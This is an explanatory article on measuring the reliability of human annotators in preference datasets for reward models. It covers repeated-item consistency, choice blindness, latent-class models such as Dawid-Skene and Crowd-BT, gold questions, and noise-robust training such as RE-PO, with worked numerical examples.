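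The three equivalent pairs provide better evidence. Annotators scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 70.8 percent of the time, and more than 30 points apart 16.7 percent of the time. Both prompts in one pair ask how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, but in different technical terms. One annotator scored them 100 and 0, and 24.2 percent of annotators scored them more than 30 points apart. Only 5 percent did so for two harmless questions about the education of executives at Goldman Sachs. But both of those questions averaged 6.2, so most annotators scored them too close to the bottom of the scale for a second score to be much lower.

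PluriHarms never repeats a prompt exactly, so it can't separate the variation caused by wording from the variation that would appear if people scored an identical prompt twice.

### The 44 identical repeats

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the inconsistent PRISM pairs with the same prompt, response and model. This left 44 cases, with gaps that ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged about 35. They sorted the cases into four types.

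| Type | Cases | Average gap | Example, with one person's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 | An ordinary reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact (confusion or inattention) | 4 | 31.0 | A response that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 | Agreement with the user's view of people who lead insurrections: 63 and 85 |

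The 25 non-attitudes make up 57 percent of these cases, but this is not their share in PRISM as a whole, because the researchers selected only cases with a gap of at least 15 points. They do not report how many identical repeats received similar scores.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, found 44 cases, by coincidence the same number, in which a participant scored identical responses to an identical prompt, without selecting for a gap between the scores. The median gap was 1 point, the average was 5.8, and three quarters of the gaps were 6.25 points or less. When different participants scored an identical response, the gap between the highest and lowest scores averaged 35.4 points. Participants were evidently much more consistent with themselves than with each other. However, most of the 44 repeats arose when two related models gave the same answer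 to one prompt, so participants saw the copies together and could easily score them alike.

Many of the cases that Ghafouri and colleagues selected may also come from a single turn, although they describe the scores as given on different occasions. After the opening turn, PRISM shows two responses from the same model, which are sometimes identical. Several of the published examples, such as a reply to a user's thanks for advice, clearly come from the middle of a conversation. Participants had to choose one response at each turn, and *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that they gave the chosen responses an average score of 81.7, against 54.1 for the rest. Someone choosing between two identical responses might have moved one slider up just to mark the choice.

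This can't explain every case. The three scores for the greeting must come from more than one turn, because the opening turn shows each model's response once and later turns show two responses. But one of those scores is exactly 50, and three more of the nine PRISM examples in the paper each include one score of exactly 50. Participants never saw the numbers, so they should rarely have landed on exactly 50 by chance. If the slider started in the middle, some participants may have left it there.

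Sorting the cases also took judgment. The researchers asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, and classified all 18 greetings and other generic exchanges as non-attitudes. They acknowledge that others might classify borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores. The 44 cases show that large reversals on identical content occur, but they can't establish how common these reversals are and are weak evidence about why people make them.

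### Are inconsistent annotators more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistency in PluriHarms has a direction. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured the variance of each annotator's scores within each theme. They divided this variance by the variance of random sets of the same annotator's scores. A ratio near 1 means the annotator's scores vary as much within a theme as across randomly chosen prompts.

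Annotators below the median ratio gave harm scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than those above it. The correlation between an annotator's ratio and average harm score was −0.65. The researchers then simulated panels by drawing five annotators at a time and taking a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. They report that filtering out the more inconsistent annotators changed the majority vote for 18.6 percent of prompts.

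This ratio is a questionable measure of inconsistency because the prompts within a theme differ. Suppose a strict annotator gives all six prompts about self-injury a score of 95. A more selective annotator gives 20 to the three that ask how to avoid the risks and 90 to the three that ask for methods. The selective annotator's scores have a lower average and much more variance, so the ratio may well be higher, even though this annotator followed a clear rule, the same one the researchers applied to the self-injury pair.

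The upper limit of the scale adds to the problem, since anyone who scores a whole theme near 100 has little room to vary. Dividing by the annotator's overall variance corrects for people who score every prompt high, but not for people who score all the dangerous themes near 100 and the harmless ones near 0. Part of the correlation between strictness and consistency may therefore be an artifact of the ratio, and filtering by the ratio could remove more lenient or more discriminating views of harm along with the noise.

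Panels from the more consistent half of annotators changed the majority on 17 prompts compared with panels drawn from all annotators, and panels from the less consistent half changed it on 11. This is another reason for caution, because some changes would probably occur whenever a smaller group replaced the whole. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators in this way would improve a reward model.

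Most annotators' scores varied less within themes than across random sets of prompts. The ratio between the two varied continuously from person to person, with no separate cluster of bad annotators. Demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so developers could not use them to screen out inconsistent annotators in advance.

One objection to their argument is that better noise models already solve the problem, for example by giving every annotator and every item its own error parameters. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models can be useful, but argue that different causes need different remedies. They recommend that developers exclude non-attitudes, ask a better question when people construct their preferences, fix a confusing interface, and keep genuine preferences. This is a good reason to investigate causes as well as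 estimate error rates. They also argue that standard noise models are poorly suited to errors that lean toward leniency. This is less convincing, because the evidence for that lean is the questionable ratio, and a model could include a parameter for each annotator's leniency.

Another objection is that annotators were inconsistent because they weren't paying attention. The researchers reply that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks and answer clear items consistently, and that it depends on content and wording. But attention may also depend on content, since people might skim a greeting and then read a question about abortion carefully. Passing an attention check also doesn't prove that someone was attentive throughout the task.

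### Defending a choice one did not make

An auditor could show annotators their old labels and ask whether they stand by them, instead of repeating the comparison. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people would notice if the record of their choice were wrong. Fifty participants each judged 20 comparisons from HH. For ten of the comparisons, after the participant chose, Wu showed a single response on a new page, said the participant had selected it, and asked why. On four of those ten pages, it was the response the participant had rejected.

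Participants failed to report 91 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people reported none. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, people missed 87 percent of swaps. In one of Wu's examples, a participant chose a response explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The page then showed the other response, which said Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

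The swap came after the choice, so the 91 percent doesn't measure how often labels are wrong. Participants may have had good reasons for their original choices, and might have made the same choices again. The experiment shows that people don't monitor their choices closely, at least when they can no longer see both responses. Some annotation platforms keep both on the screen, which would make a swap easier to notice.

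The 91 percent figure also understates how much participants remembered. In 34.5 percent of the swaps, they reported nothing wrong but gave reasons that fitted the response they had originally chosen. Their reasons fitted the response swapped in for another 21 percent, and were too vague to classify for the remaining 35.5 percent. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swapping afterwards, so some of them may have noticed it and kept quiet.

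If an auditor shows annotators an old label and asks them to confirm it, they may therefore defend whatever label they see. The delay and the anonymous reasons in Weber-Genzel and colleagues' procedure reduced this risk. Asking annotators to choose again without showing them their earlier answer avoids it. Wu leaves such a retest to future work and uses separate experiments to study how corrupted labels affect reward models.

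### Could working conditions change the answers?

If an annotator's answers change at random, the changes should go in both directions about equally often. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that some changes go mostly one way. They define a rater state shift as a sustained, systematic change in an annotator's emotions, attention or self-control caused by working conditions. They hypothesize that people under prolonged strain come to prefer responses that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation and delay practical advice.

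They use a simple model to show how this could affect training. They assume that annotators make a fraction f of the labels under strain, and that strain raises the probability of choosing the more validating response by δ. The overall probability then rises by fδ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a comparison that would have split evenly becomes 53 to 47, which adds about 0.12 to the margin in favor of the validating response. Under the KL penalty, an ideally optimized language model multiplies the relative odds of that response by exp(0.12/τ), or about 3.3 when τ = 0.1.

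These values of f and δ are only illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not yet collected any data, and the evidence of strain they cite comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling. They make five predictions:

- Annotators' preference for unconditional validation grows with their cumulative exposure to distressing content.
- Affected language models show the validating style most strongly on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral questions.
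- Models trained with different groups of annotators under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
- On prompts about distress, affected models validate much more than they redirect the user toward advice or resources.
- On borderline safety prompts, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, affected models offer support more often than a formulaic refusal.

Only the prediction about exposure concerns annotators directly, and testing it requires company records. The other predictions concern the finished models, whose style could have other causes, such as a deliberate decision to make them warmer. The planned pilot study would compare three versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open model, on 200 prompts. The preference judgments used to train Tulu came from GPT-4o, so the pilot can test whether the proposed measures of style work, but not whether strain changes human labels.

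A developer could test this more directly by giving annotators the same comparisons at the beginning and end of a long assignment on distressing material, with a control group working on neutral material. If 20 of 100 answers changed and 17 of those moved toward the more validating response, random slips would be an unlikely explanation. The hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable over time after allowing for changes in topics, models and instructions.

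### What a consistent annotator can still get wrong

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest making 5 to 8 percent of each annotator's items repeats, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. They estimate that this would add $250 to a $5,000 project in which five annotators label 2,000 items each. Each annotator would see about 100 repeats, so for someone who truly gives the same answer 80 percent of the time, the estimated rate would have a standard error of 4 percentage points. The median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons and would get only three to five repeats under the same policy. That is far too few to judge an individual, but the pooled results could still show how repeatable the dataset's labels are overall.

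The order of the responses should change between the two showings. An annotator who always clicks on the left-hand response will repeat every label if the order stays the same and reverse every label if it changes. Changing the order does not expose a preference for long answers or a mistaken belief, such as thinking Zuma is still president.

Asking the same question twice also doesn't show whether an annotator interprets the instructions in their own way. Two annotators who understand "helpful" differently can both repeat their answers perfectly. Their labels reflect real preferences, but at least one of them is answering a different question from the one the developers meant to ask. To find such differences, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend testing whether particular items work differently for different groups, and interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they interpret the criteria.

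## How can error rates be estimated without an answer key?

Repeated questions show how often an annotator's answers change, not how often they are wrong. Counting wrong answers ordinarily requires an answer key, but latent-class models use other annotators' labels instead. The best-known one comes from medicine, where *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates for entries in patient records when the patient's true response is unavailable.

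### The Dawid-Skene model

The model assumes that every comparison has one correct label, which nobody observes. It describes each annotator by a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each answer for each correct label. With two possible labels, the table has two free entries: the probability of answering A when A is correct, and the probability of answering B when B is correct. If these are equal, the table reduces to one number, the annotator's probability of giving the correct label, which is called reliability.

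The model also assumes conditional independence, which means that among comparisons with the same correct label, knowing one annotator's answer doesn't help predict another's. Annotators can have different error rates, but the assumption fails if they tend to err on the same comparisons.

Suppose for now that an auditor knows the reliabilities. An annotator with a reliability of 0.9 prefers the Ramaphosa response (A), and two annotators with reliabilities of 0.6 prefer the Zuma response (B). Before anyone answers, A and B are equally likely to be correct. If A is correct, these three answers have a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is correct, they have a probability of 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that A is correct is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, although a majority vote would have chosen B.

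The same calculation can be written as a weighted vote, in which an annotator with reliability r has a weight of ln(r / (1 − r)). The weight is 2.20 at a reliability of 0.9 and 0.41 at 0.6, so it would take six of the weaker annotators to outvote the stronger one. An annotator at 0.5 has zero weight, and one below 0.5 has a negative weight. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) proves that this vote makes the fewest errors possible if annotators err independently and the reliabilities are correct.

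In a real audit the reliabilities are unknown too. If the auditor had the correct labels, estimating reliabilities would only require counting, and if the auditor had the reliabilities, the calculation above would give the probable labels. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm starts with a guess, usually the majority vote, and alternates between the two:

1. In the expectation step, it takes the current confusion matrices as correct and computes the probability of each possible label for every comparison.
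2. In the maximization step, it takes those probabilities as correct and re-estimates every confusion matrix, along with how common each label is.

In the example, A has a probability of 0.8, so the second step counts the first annotator's answer as 0.8 correct and 0.2 wrong, and each of the other annotators' answers as 0.2 correct and 0.8 wrong. Adding up these fractions over all of an annotator's comparisons gives the annotator's new reliability. The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. Dawid and Skene call the method "slow but sure" because no round makes the fit worse. It can still stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so the result can depend on the starting guess.

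### Why three annotators are enough

The rates at which annotators agree with each other are enough to recover their reliabilities, so this procedure is not circular, even though it judges annotators by labels it infers from the same annotators. With three annotators, the calculation fits on one line.

Code each label as +1 for A and −1 for B, and let c = 2 × reliability − 1, so that c is 1 for a perfect annotator and 0 for someone who guesses. Multiply two annotators' labels on the same comparison. The product is +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree, whichever label is correct. If they err independently, the average product over many comparisons is c₁c₂. Reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 correspond to c values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and they give these averages:

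| Pair of annotators | Average product | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.48 | 74% |
| First and third | 0.32 | 66% |
| Second and third | 0.24 | 62% |

An auditor who sees only these agreement rates can work backward. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third leaves only the first annotator's c:

c₁² = (c₁c₂ × c₁c₃) / (c₂c₃) = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64

So c₁ is 0.8 and the first annotator's reliability is 0.9. The same calculation gives the reliabilities of the other two. Bonald and Combes base their estimator on this identity. For each annotator, they use the pair of other annotators whose labels are most strongly related to each other.

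The identity gives c₁ squared, so it doesn't determine the sign of c₁. Annotators with reliabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would agree with each other exactly as often as those with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The auditor has to assume that annotators are right more often than wrong on average, which agreement data can't confirm.

Two annotators are too few to determine their reliabilities, because a product of 0.48 fits 0.9 and 0.8 as well as 0.74 and 1. The EM algorithm will produce estimates anyway. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran, 2026) used Dawid-Skene to merge the answers of two language models that sorted more than 35,000 code comments into six types of task. Two annotators and six categories yield 35 independent frequencies, but the full model has 65 unknowns. Without further constraints, the estimates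 depend partly on the starting guess.

Three annotators are enough only if they share many comparisons. Suppose the second and third share 67, the total number that the median annotator in Community Alignment made. The average product of their labels then has a standard error of about 0.12. If that average were 0.12 instead of 0.24, and the other two products were exact, the identity would give c₁² = 1.28, which is impossible. If it were 0.36, the first annotator's estimated reliability would be 0.83.

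Bonald and Combes prove that the number of comparisons any method needs to reach a given precision grows in proportion to 1/(α²a⁴), where α is the chance that an annotator labels a given comparison and a measures how informative the best other annotators available are, on the same scale as c. Halving α quadruples the number of comparisons needed, and halving a multiplies it by sixteen. Datasets with weak annotators and little overlap are therefore very hard to audit this way, and auditing HH this way is impossible because it has only one label per comparison.

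### What happens when annotators share a bias

Now suppose that the second and third annotators both lean toward longer responses. Their reliabilities are still 0.8 and 0.7, but they tend to be wrong on the same comparisons. Independent annotators would both be wrong 6 percent of the time, and these two are both wrong 12 percent of the time. Their agreement rises from 62 to 74 percent, and their average product rises from 0.24 to 0.48. The first annotator hasn't changed at all, but the identity gives new estimates for everyone:

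| Annotator | True reliability | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Second | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Third | 0.70 | 0.78 |

The best annotator now ties for last. When the first annotator chooses A and the other two choose B, the model gives B a probability of 0.92, but A is correct in 64 percent of such cases because the other two often agree due to their shared bias. An auditor who trusted the model would flag the first annotator's label as a probable mistake and replace it with one that is usually wrong.

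If all three annotators share the bias, the model can fail completely. Suppose they ignore quality and choose the longer response 90 percent of the time, each deviating independently, and the longer response is better in half the comparisons. Each annotator is then right half the time. But every pair has an average product of 0.64, the same as three independent annotators with reliabilities of 0.9, so the model estimates 0.9 for each. The hidden label that explains their agreement is which response is longer, so the estimate measures how often they choose the longer response rather than the better one.

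Differences in difficulty cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose three annotators are right 95 percent of the time on easy comparisons and 55 percent of the time on hard ones, and half the comparisons are hard. Each has an overall reliability of 0.75, but the model estimates 0.82 because all three are more accurate on the same comparisons. In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) argue that ignoring difficulty biases the training data that Dawid-Skene produces, and they add parameters for each item's difficulty and for guessing.

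The same reasoning applies to non-attitudes. As an earlier example showed, 63 percent agreement can mean that everyone is wrong about a quarter of the time, or that people have no preference on most comparisons. The model would count the disagreement as error in both cases, because three annotators' labels fit both explanations equally well. A fourth annotator's labels could in principle distinguish them. All four annotators would agree on 35 percent of comparisons if many comparisons had no preferred answer, and on 33 percent if everyone erred independently, but detecting a gap that small takes thousands of comparisons.

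### Can the labels reveal the dependence?

With only three annotators, the estimates reproduce all three agreement rates exactly, so the fit looks perfect even when it is wrong. A fourth annotator makes a check possible. Add one with a reliability of 0.8 who errs independently of the rest. The second and third annotators' agreement is now too high to fit with the other pairs, so the auditor can see that somebody's errors are related. But two different explanations fit the data equally well:

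| Annotator | Reliability if the second and third share a bias | Reliability if the first and fourth share a bias |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Second | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Third | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Fourth | 0.80 | 0.71 |

If errors are equally common whichever label is correct, both explanations predict the same frequency for every combination of the four labels, so more data would not show which is true.

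Medical statisticians have measured how often this goes wrong, because they use the same model to assess diagnostic tests when no perfect test exists. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, of which the first two tended to miss the same patients. They generated 1,000 datasets for each of 504 settings, fitted a model that assumed independence, and applied three common checks of fit. The checks detected a problem in 65 to 74 percent of cases, but they identified the related pair only 10 to 12 percent of the time and wrongly pointed to the third and fourth tests 50 to 65 percent of the time. The ambiguity in the table above is probably part of the reason.

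The simulations also confirm that the model typically overestimates the sensitivity (the share of sick patients detected) of the two related tests. The median overestimate was 9 percentage points, and in the worst settings it reached about 40.

An auditor could add the dependence to the model, but each added term is another unknown. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, note that the data may then contain too little information for a unique estimate. Researchers also often don't know whether diagnostic tests are related at all, or whether the relation holds for sick patients, healthy ones or both, according to Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*. Okkaoglu and her coauthors consider it ideal to specify the dependence in advance,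 from knowledge of how the tests work.

Researchers who combine the verdicts of several language models face the same difficulty, since models with similar training make similar mistakes. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) adds terms for related pairs of judges. *CARE* (2026) adds hidden factors, such as verbosity, that can influence all judges. *JABER* (2026) treats both correctness and shared bias as possible explanations for agreement while it collects further judgments. These methods are more realistic than assuming independence, but agreement alone still can't show which hidden factor is quality and which is verbosity, so the auditor needs an assumption or trusted labels to tell them apart.

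### Coding the labels by a suspected bias

A confusion matrix can reveal a bias only if the bias concerns the matrix's categories. In preference data, the categories A and B usually mean the left and right responses. This matrix can show that an annotator favors the left side of the screen, but not that they favor longer responses, because the longer response is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right.

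An auditor who suspects length bias can recode the labels before fitting the model. The two possible correct labels become "longer is better" and "shorter is better", and each annotator's answer becomes "longer" or "shorter". Consider two annotators who are each right 75 percent of the time when both labels are equally common:

| | Right when longer is better | Right when shorter is better |
|---|---|---|
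| Unbiased annotator | 75% | 75% |
| Length-biased annotator | 95% | 55% |

A model with one reliability per annotator can't distinguish these two annotators. With the recoded labels, the bias appears as a difference between two entries in the matrix, which the model can use. When the biased annotator chooses the longer response, the odds that it is better rise by a factor of only 0.95/0.45, or about 2. When the same annotator chooses the shorter response, the odds that it is better rise by a factor of 0.55/0.05, or 11, because someone who prefers length rarely chooses the shorter response unless it is better. The unbiased annotator's choice changes the odds by a factor of 3 either way.

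This works best when annotators differ in how biased they are, as some do. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that three of four language model judges were biased toward length and the fourth, Skywork, was not. Recoding would show that difference directly.

Recoding can sometimes also expose a bias that all the annotators share. Three annotators who ignore quality and choose the longer response 90 percent of the time seem highly reliable under the original coding. After recoding, they agree only as often as chance predicts for three people who each say "longer" 90 percent of the time, so they no longer seem reliable. This works only if the bias is equally strong on every comparison. If people favor a response more when it is much longer, they will still agree more than chance predicts, and the two hidden classes may be "much longer" and "slightly longer". The auditor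 also has to suspect the right feature beforehand, because recoding by length won't reveal that annotators prefer responses that flatter the user.

### From single comparisons to a ranking

Dawid-Skene treats every comparison as a separate question, so it needs several people to answer each one. If the same items appear in many comparisons, an auditor can also check each answer against the answers to related comparisons. An annotator who prefers X to Y contradicts colleagues who prefer Y to Z and Z to X, even if nobody else compared X with Y.

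Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, combined this idea with the Bradley-Terry model. In their method, Crowd-BT, each item i has a score sᵢ and each annotator k has a reliability ηₖ:

P(annotator k prefers i to j) = ηₖ σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) + (1 − ηₖ) σ(sⱼ − sᵢ)

If ηₖ is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. An ηₖ of 0.9 is equivalent to reversing one label in ten at random. At 0.5 the probability is always one half, so the annotator's labels have no effect on the scores. At 0 the annotator reverses every preference, and the model recovers the information by inverting the labels. Fitting alternates between improving the scores and the reliabilities.

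Chen and colleagues tested the method on simulated rankings of 100 items, with 400 pairs and ten annotators for each pair. They started the fitting either by assuming that every annotator was perfect or by using each annotator's results on five pairs with known answers. The table gives the share of all item pairs that each method put in the right order.

| Average reliability | Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, starting from perfect | Crowd-BT, starting from five known pairs |
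|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 0.882 | 0.899 | 0.899 |
| 0.67 | 0.800 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| 0.50 | 0.542 | 0.849 | 0.850 |
| 0.33 | 0.171 | 0.109 | 0.897 |
| 0.17 | 0.144 | 0.122 | 0.878 |

The last two rows show the sign problem from the three-annotator identity. When most annotators are usually wrong, Crowd-BT produces an almost exactly reversed ranking, because reversing both the ranking and the annotators' reliabilities fits the labels equally well. Five known answers per annotator are enough to correct the ranking's direction.

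The simulated annotators erred independently and at a constant rate, which favors the method. In *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets*, Liao, Kar and Fidler (2021) found that simulations with uniformly random errors gave overly optimistic results in image labeling, because real workers confuse particular categories with each other.

On real data the gain was much smaller. Chen and colleagues collected 12,728 comparisons from 624 people, who judged the relative reading difficulty of passages from 491 documents. At its best setting, Crowd-BT put 69.8 percent of document pairs in the right order, compared with 68.2 percent for Bradley-Terry. Taking a majority vote on each pair first gave at most 67.0 percent. The annotators were already fairly good, so there was less to correct. Crowd-BT also estimated that about half of them were perfect.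 That is hard to believe, but with about 20 comparisons per person, a few mistakes are difficult to distinguish from close calls.

BBQ, a newer method from *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2025), works better with careless annotators. In its model, each annotator has a probability q of judging properly and otherwise picks at random. This is the same formula as Crowd-BT with q = 2η − 1, except that no annotator can be worse than random. BBQ also adds priors that keep estimates from small samples away from extremes, and it fits the model with an EM algorithm.

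The researchers resampled the annotators in several datasets thousands of times and checked how often each method put the right item first. Among annotators of compressed images who had not gone through a screening for eyesight and display quality, BBQ succeeded 61 percent of the time, Crowd-BT 32 percent and a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model without reliabilities 24 percent. Among screened annotators, all three succeeded at least 97 percent of the time. The overall rankings hardly differed between methods in either group, so the advantage lay mainly in picking the winner. (Aczel and Theis worked for Mabyduck, the company that funded the collection of these image comparisons and sells services of this kind.)

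BBQ needs several annotators and many comparisons from each, and it is still vulnerable to biases that most annotators share. Aczel and colleagues validate its quality scores by showing that annotators with higher scores agree more with the final ranking. This pattern should appear whether the scores measure reliability or how closely an annotator follows a shared bias.

Both methods are also hard to apply to reward model data, where a chatbot's response usually appears in only one or a few comparisons. Each document in the reading study appeared in about 50. If every response has its own score, the model can explain almost any label by adjusting the two scores, which leaves no evidence about the annotator's reliability. One solution is to score whole language models instead of individual responses, as leaderboards do, but those scores don't show which response was better. The other is to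 have a neural network compute the scores from the text, so that similar responses get similar scores, and to learn the annotators' reliabilities at the same time.

### Checking annotators directly

A company that controls its own data collection can add questions whose answers it trusts, instead of relying only on agreement between annotators. These are often called gold questions. Surveys have long used something similar, attention checks such as "Please select the first option."

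In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that a good gold question has a clear answer and looks like an ordinary comparison. They propose using the comparisons on which a reward model is most confident. On most of six datasets, the reward model's choice matched the human label in more than 90 percent of the tenth of comparisons on which it was most confident. In an experiment with 90 annotators, they compared these questions with explicit instructions to choose a certain response. Annotators who answered all the gold questions correctly were more accurate on the other comparisons than those who missed at least one, and this gap was larger when the gold questions were realistic comparisons than when they were explicit instructions.

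Gold questions selected this way mostly detect carelessness. They are easy by design, so passing them is weak evidence that an annotator can spot a subtle factual error. If the reward model is confident because one response is long and polished, an annotator who favors long responses will also pass. An auditor can correct for this by having experts add questions in which the shorter or less flattering response is clearly better. These questions can expose a bias that all the annotators share, which agreement between annotators cannot.

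Having experts check a random sample of ordinary labels is more difficult than it sounds. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who judges a share η of comparisons carefully and chooses at random on the rest. Even a careful annotator may legitimately disagree with the expert. If p is the chance that a careful annotator prefers the first response and pₑ is the chance that the expert does, the two agree with this probability:

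P(agreement with the expert) = 1/2 + mη/2, where m is the average of 4(p − 1/2)(pₑ − 1/2)

If opinion splits 70 to 30 on every comparison, and the expert follows the same split, m is only 0.16. An annotator who is always careful agrees with the expert 58 percent of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the comparisons agrees 56.4 percent of the time. The company would need expert labels on about 10,000 comparisons to tell the two apart with a 5 percent risk of error in each direction.

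An ideal inspector could make fewer errors, but Liu, Wang and colleagues prove a lower limit on the errors of any test, even one that knows exactly how the population would divide on every comparison. Reducing the errors to a reasonable level takes at least 100 to 500 inspected labels per annotator on three of the four datasets they examined, and far fewer on the fourth, where most preferences were clear. They point out that a company with enough experts to inspect 100 to 500 labels per annotator might as well hire them to do the annotation.

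Their alternative is to repeat questions. They assume that a careful annotator gives the same answer twice with probability 1 − δ/2, which leaves some room for changes of mind, and that a careless one does so half the time:

P(same answer twice) = 1/2 + (1 − δ)η/2

With δ = 0.1, the always-careful annotator repeats 95 percent of answers, and the one who guesses on a fifth of questions repeats 86 percent. About 110 repeated questions can tell them apart with the same 5 percent risks. The paper proves that the unavoidable error in estimating η shrinks as 1/(m√n) with expert checks and as 1/((1 − δ)√n) with repeats, where n is the number of labels checked. The unavoidable error is therefore lower with repeats when annotators repeat their own answers more reliably than an expert can predict them, which is likely for matters of taste.

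But η measures care, not accuracy, so repeating comparisons still doesn't reveal mistaken beliefs. An annotator who always picks the longer response without reading would even pass as careful, because the model assumes that careless people choose at random.

The omission matters more when pay depends on the result. In the second half of the paper, annotators choose how much effort to make, and the company sees only the results of its checks. The paper compares the company's outcome with an ideal one in which it could observe effort directly. If the company pays a fixed bonus to everyone who passes a test, the shortfall from the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks per annotator. If pay rises linearly with the measured score, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and no other payment scheme can improve on that rate. Going from 100 to 400 checks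 per annotator would cut the shortfall to about 44 percent of its original size with a bonus, and to 25 percent with linear pay.

The bonus does worse because annotators who can pass comfortably reduce their effort until they are just above the threshold, where chance again decides who passes. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that the same slow rate applies to bonuses based on a broad class of statistical tests, including gold questions.

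These results assume that annotators adjust only their effort. If a company paid for consistency alone, the easiest way to earn the full amount would be to apply a simple rule to everything, such as always choosing the longer response. Paying for agreement with colleagues has a similar weakness, because annotators who expect each other to favor length would earn more by doing the same, even without colluding. Mixing in gold questions that the rule gets wrong makes this strategy less profitable, provided that annotators can't recognize those questions.

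## Can reliability be learned while the model is trained?

Gold questions and repeats have to be in place before annotators start work. Existing data usually has only one label per comparison, so an auditor can't check annotators against each other. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, a 2017 paper, notes that the EM algorithm then estimates that every annotator is perfect. This happens because the majority vote on each comparison is the annotator's own label.

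The paper's solution is to train a model on the raw labels and use its predictions as the second opinion. Suppose some annotators always choose correctly and others choose at random. The random labels mostly cancel out, so the model learns mainly from the careful annotators. It then agrees with the careful annotators on most of their comparisons and with the random ones about half the time. Annotators don't need to label the same comparisons, as long as their comparisons are similar enough for the model to generalize from one to another.

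The predictions used to check the labels have to come from a model that has not memorized them. A model that has memorized them will reproduce even the wrong labels, so every annotator will again seem perfectly reliable.

### How RE-PO works

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) use Robust Enhanced Policy Optimization (*RE-PO*) to estimate reliability during training. They apply it to DPO and similar algorithms, in which the language model being trained also supplies the scores, but the same formulas work for a separate reward model.

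RE-PO assumes that every comparison has a noise-free preference, which annotator k reports with probability ηₖ and reverses otherwise. Let p be the probability that the model currently gives to the annotator's choice, which for DPO is σ(margin). The probability of the observed label is then a mixture:

P(label) = ηₖp + (1 − ηₖ)(1 − p)

This is the Crowd-BT formula, except that a neural network computes the scores from the text, so a response can appear in just one comparison. Training has three steps, which repeat:

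1. Compute the probability that each label is correct: w = ηₖp / (ηₖp + (1 − ηₖ)(1 − p)).
2. Update the model with the weighted loss −w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p).
3. Set each annotator's reliability to the average w of that annotator's labels.

Suppose the model gives a label a probability of 0.2. If the label comes from an annotator with a reliability of 0.9, w is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 0.69. If the annotator's reliability is 0.6, w is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.32), or 0.27. The log-odds that a label is correct are the margin plus the annotator's weight in the weighted vote described earlier, ln(η / (1 − η)), so the margin is added just as another annotator's vote would be.

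The slope of the weighted loss has size w − p, which determines how strongly a label affects the update:

| Margin | Ordinary loss | RE-PO, reliability 0.9 | RE-PO, reliability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

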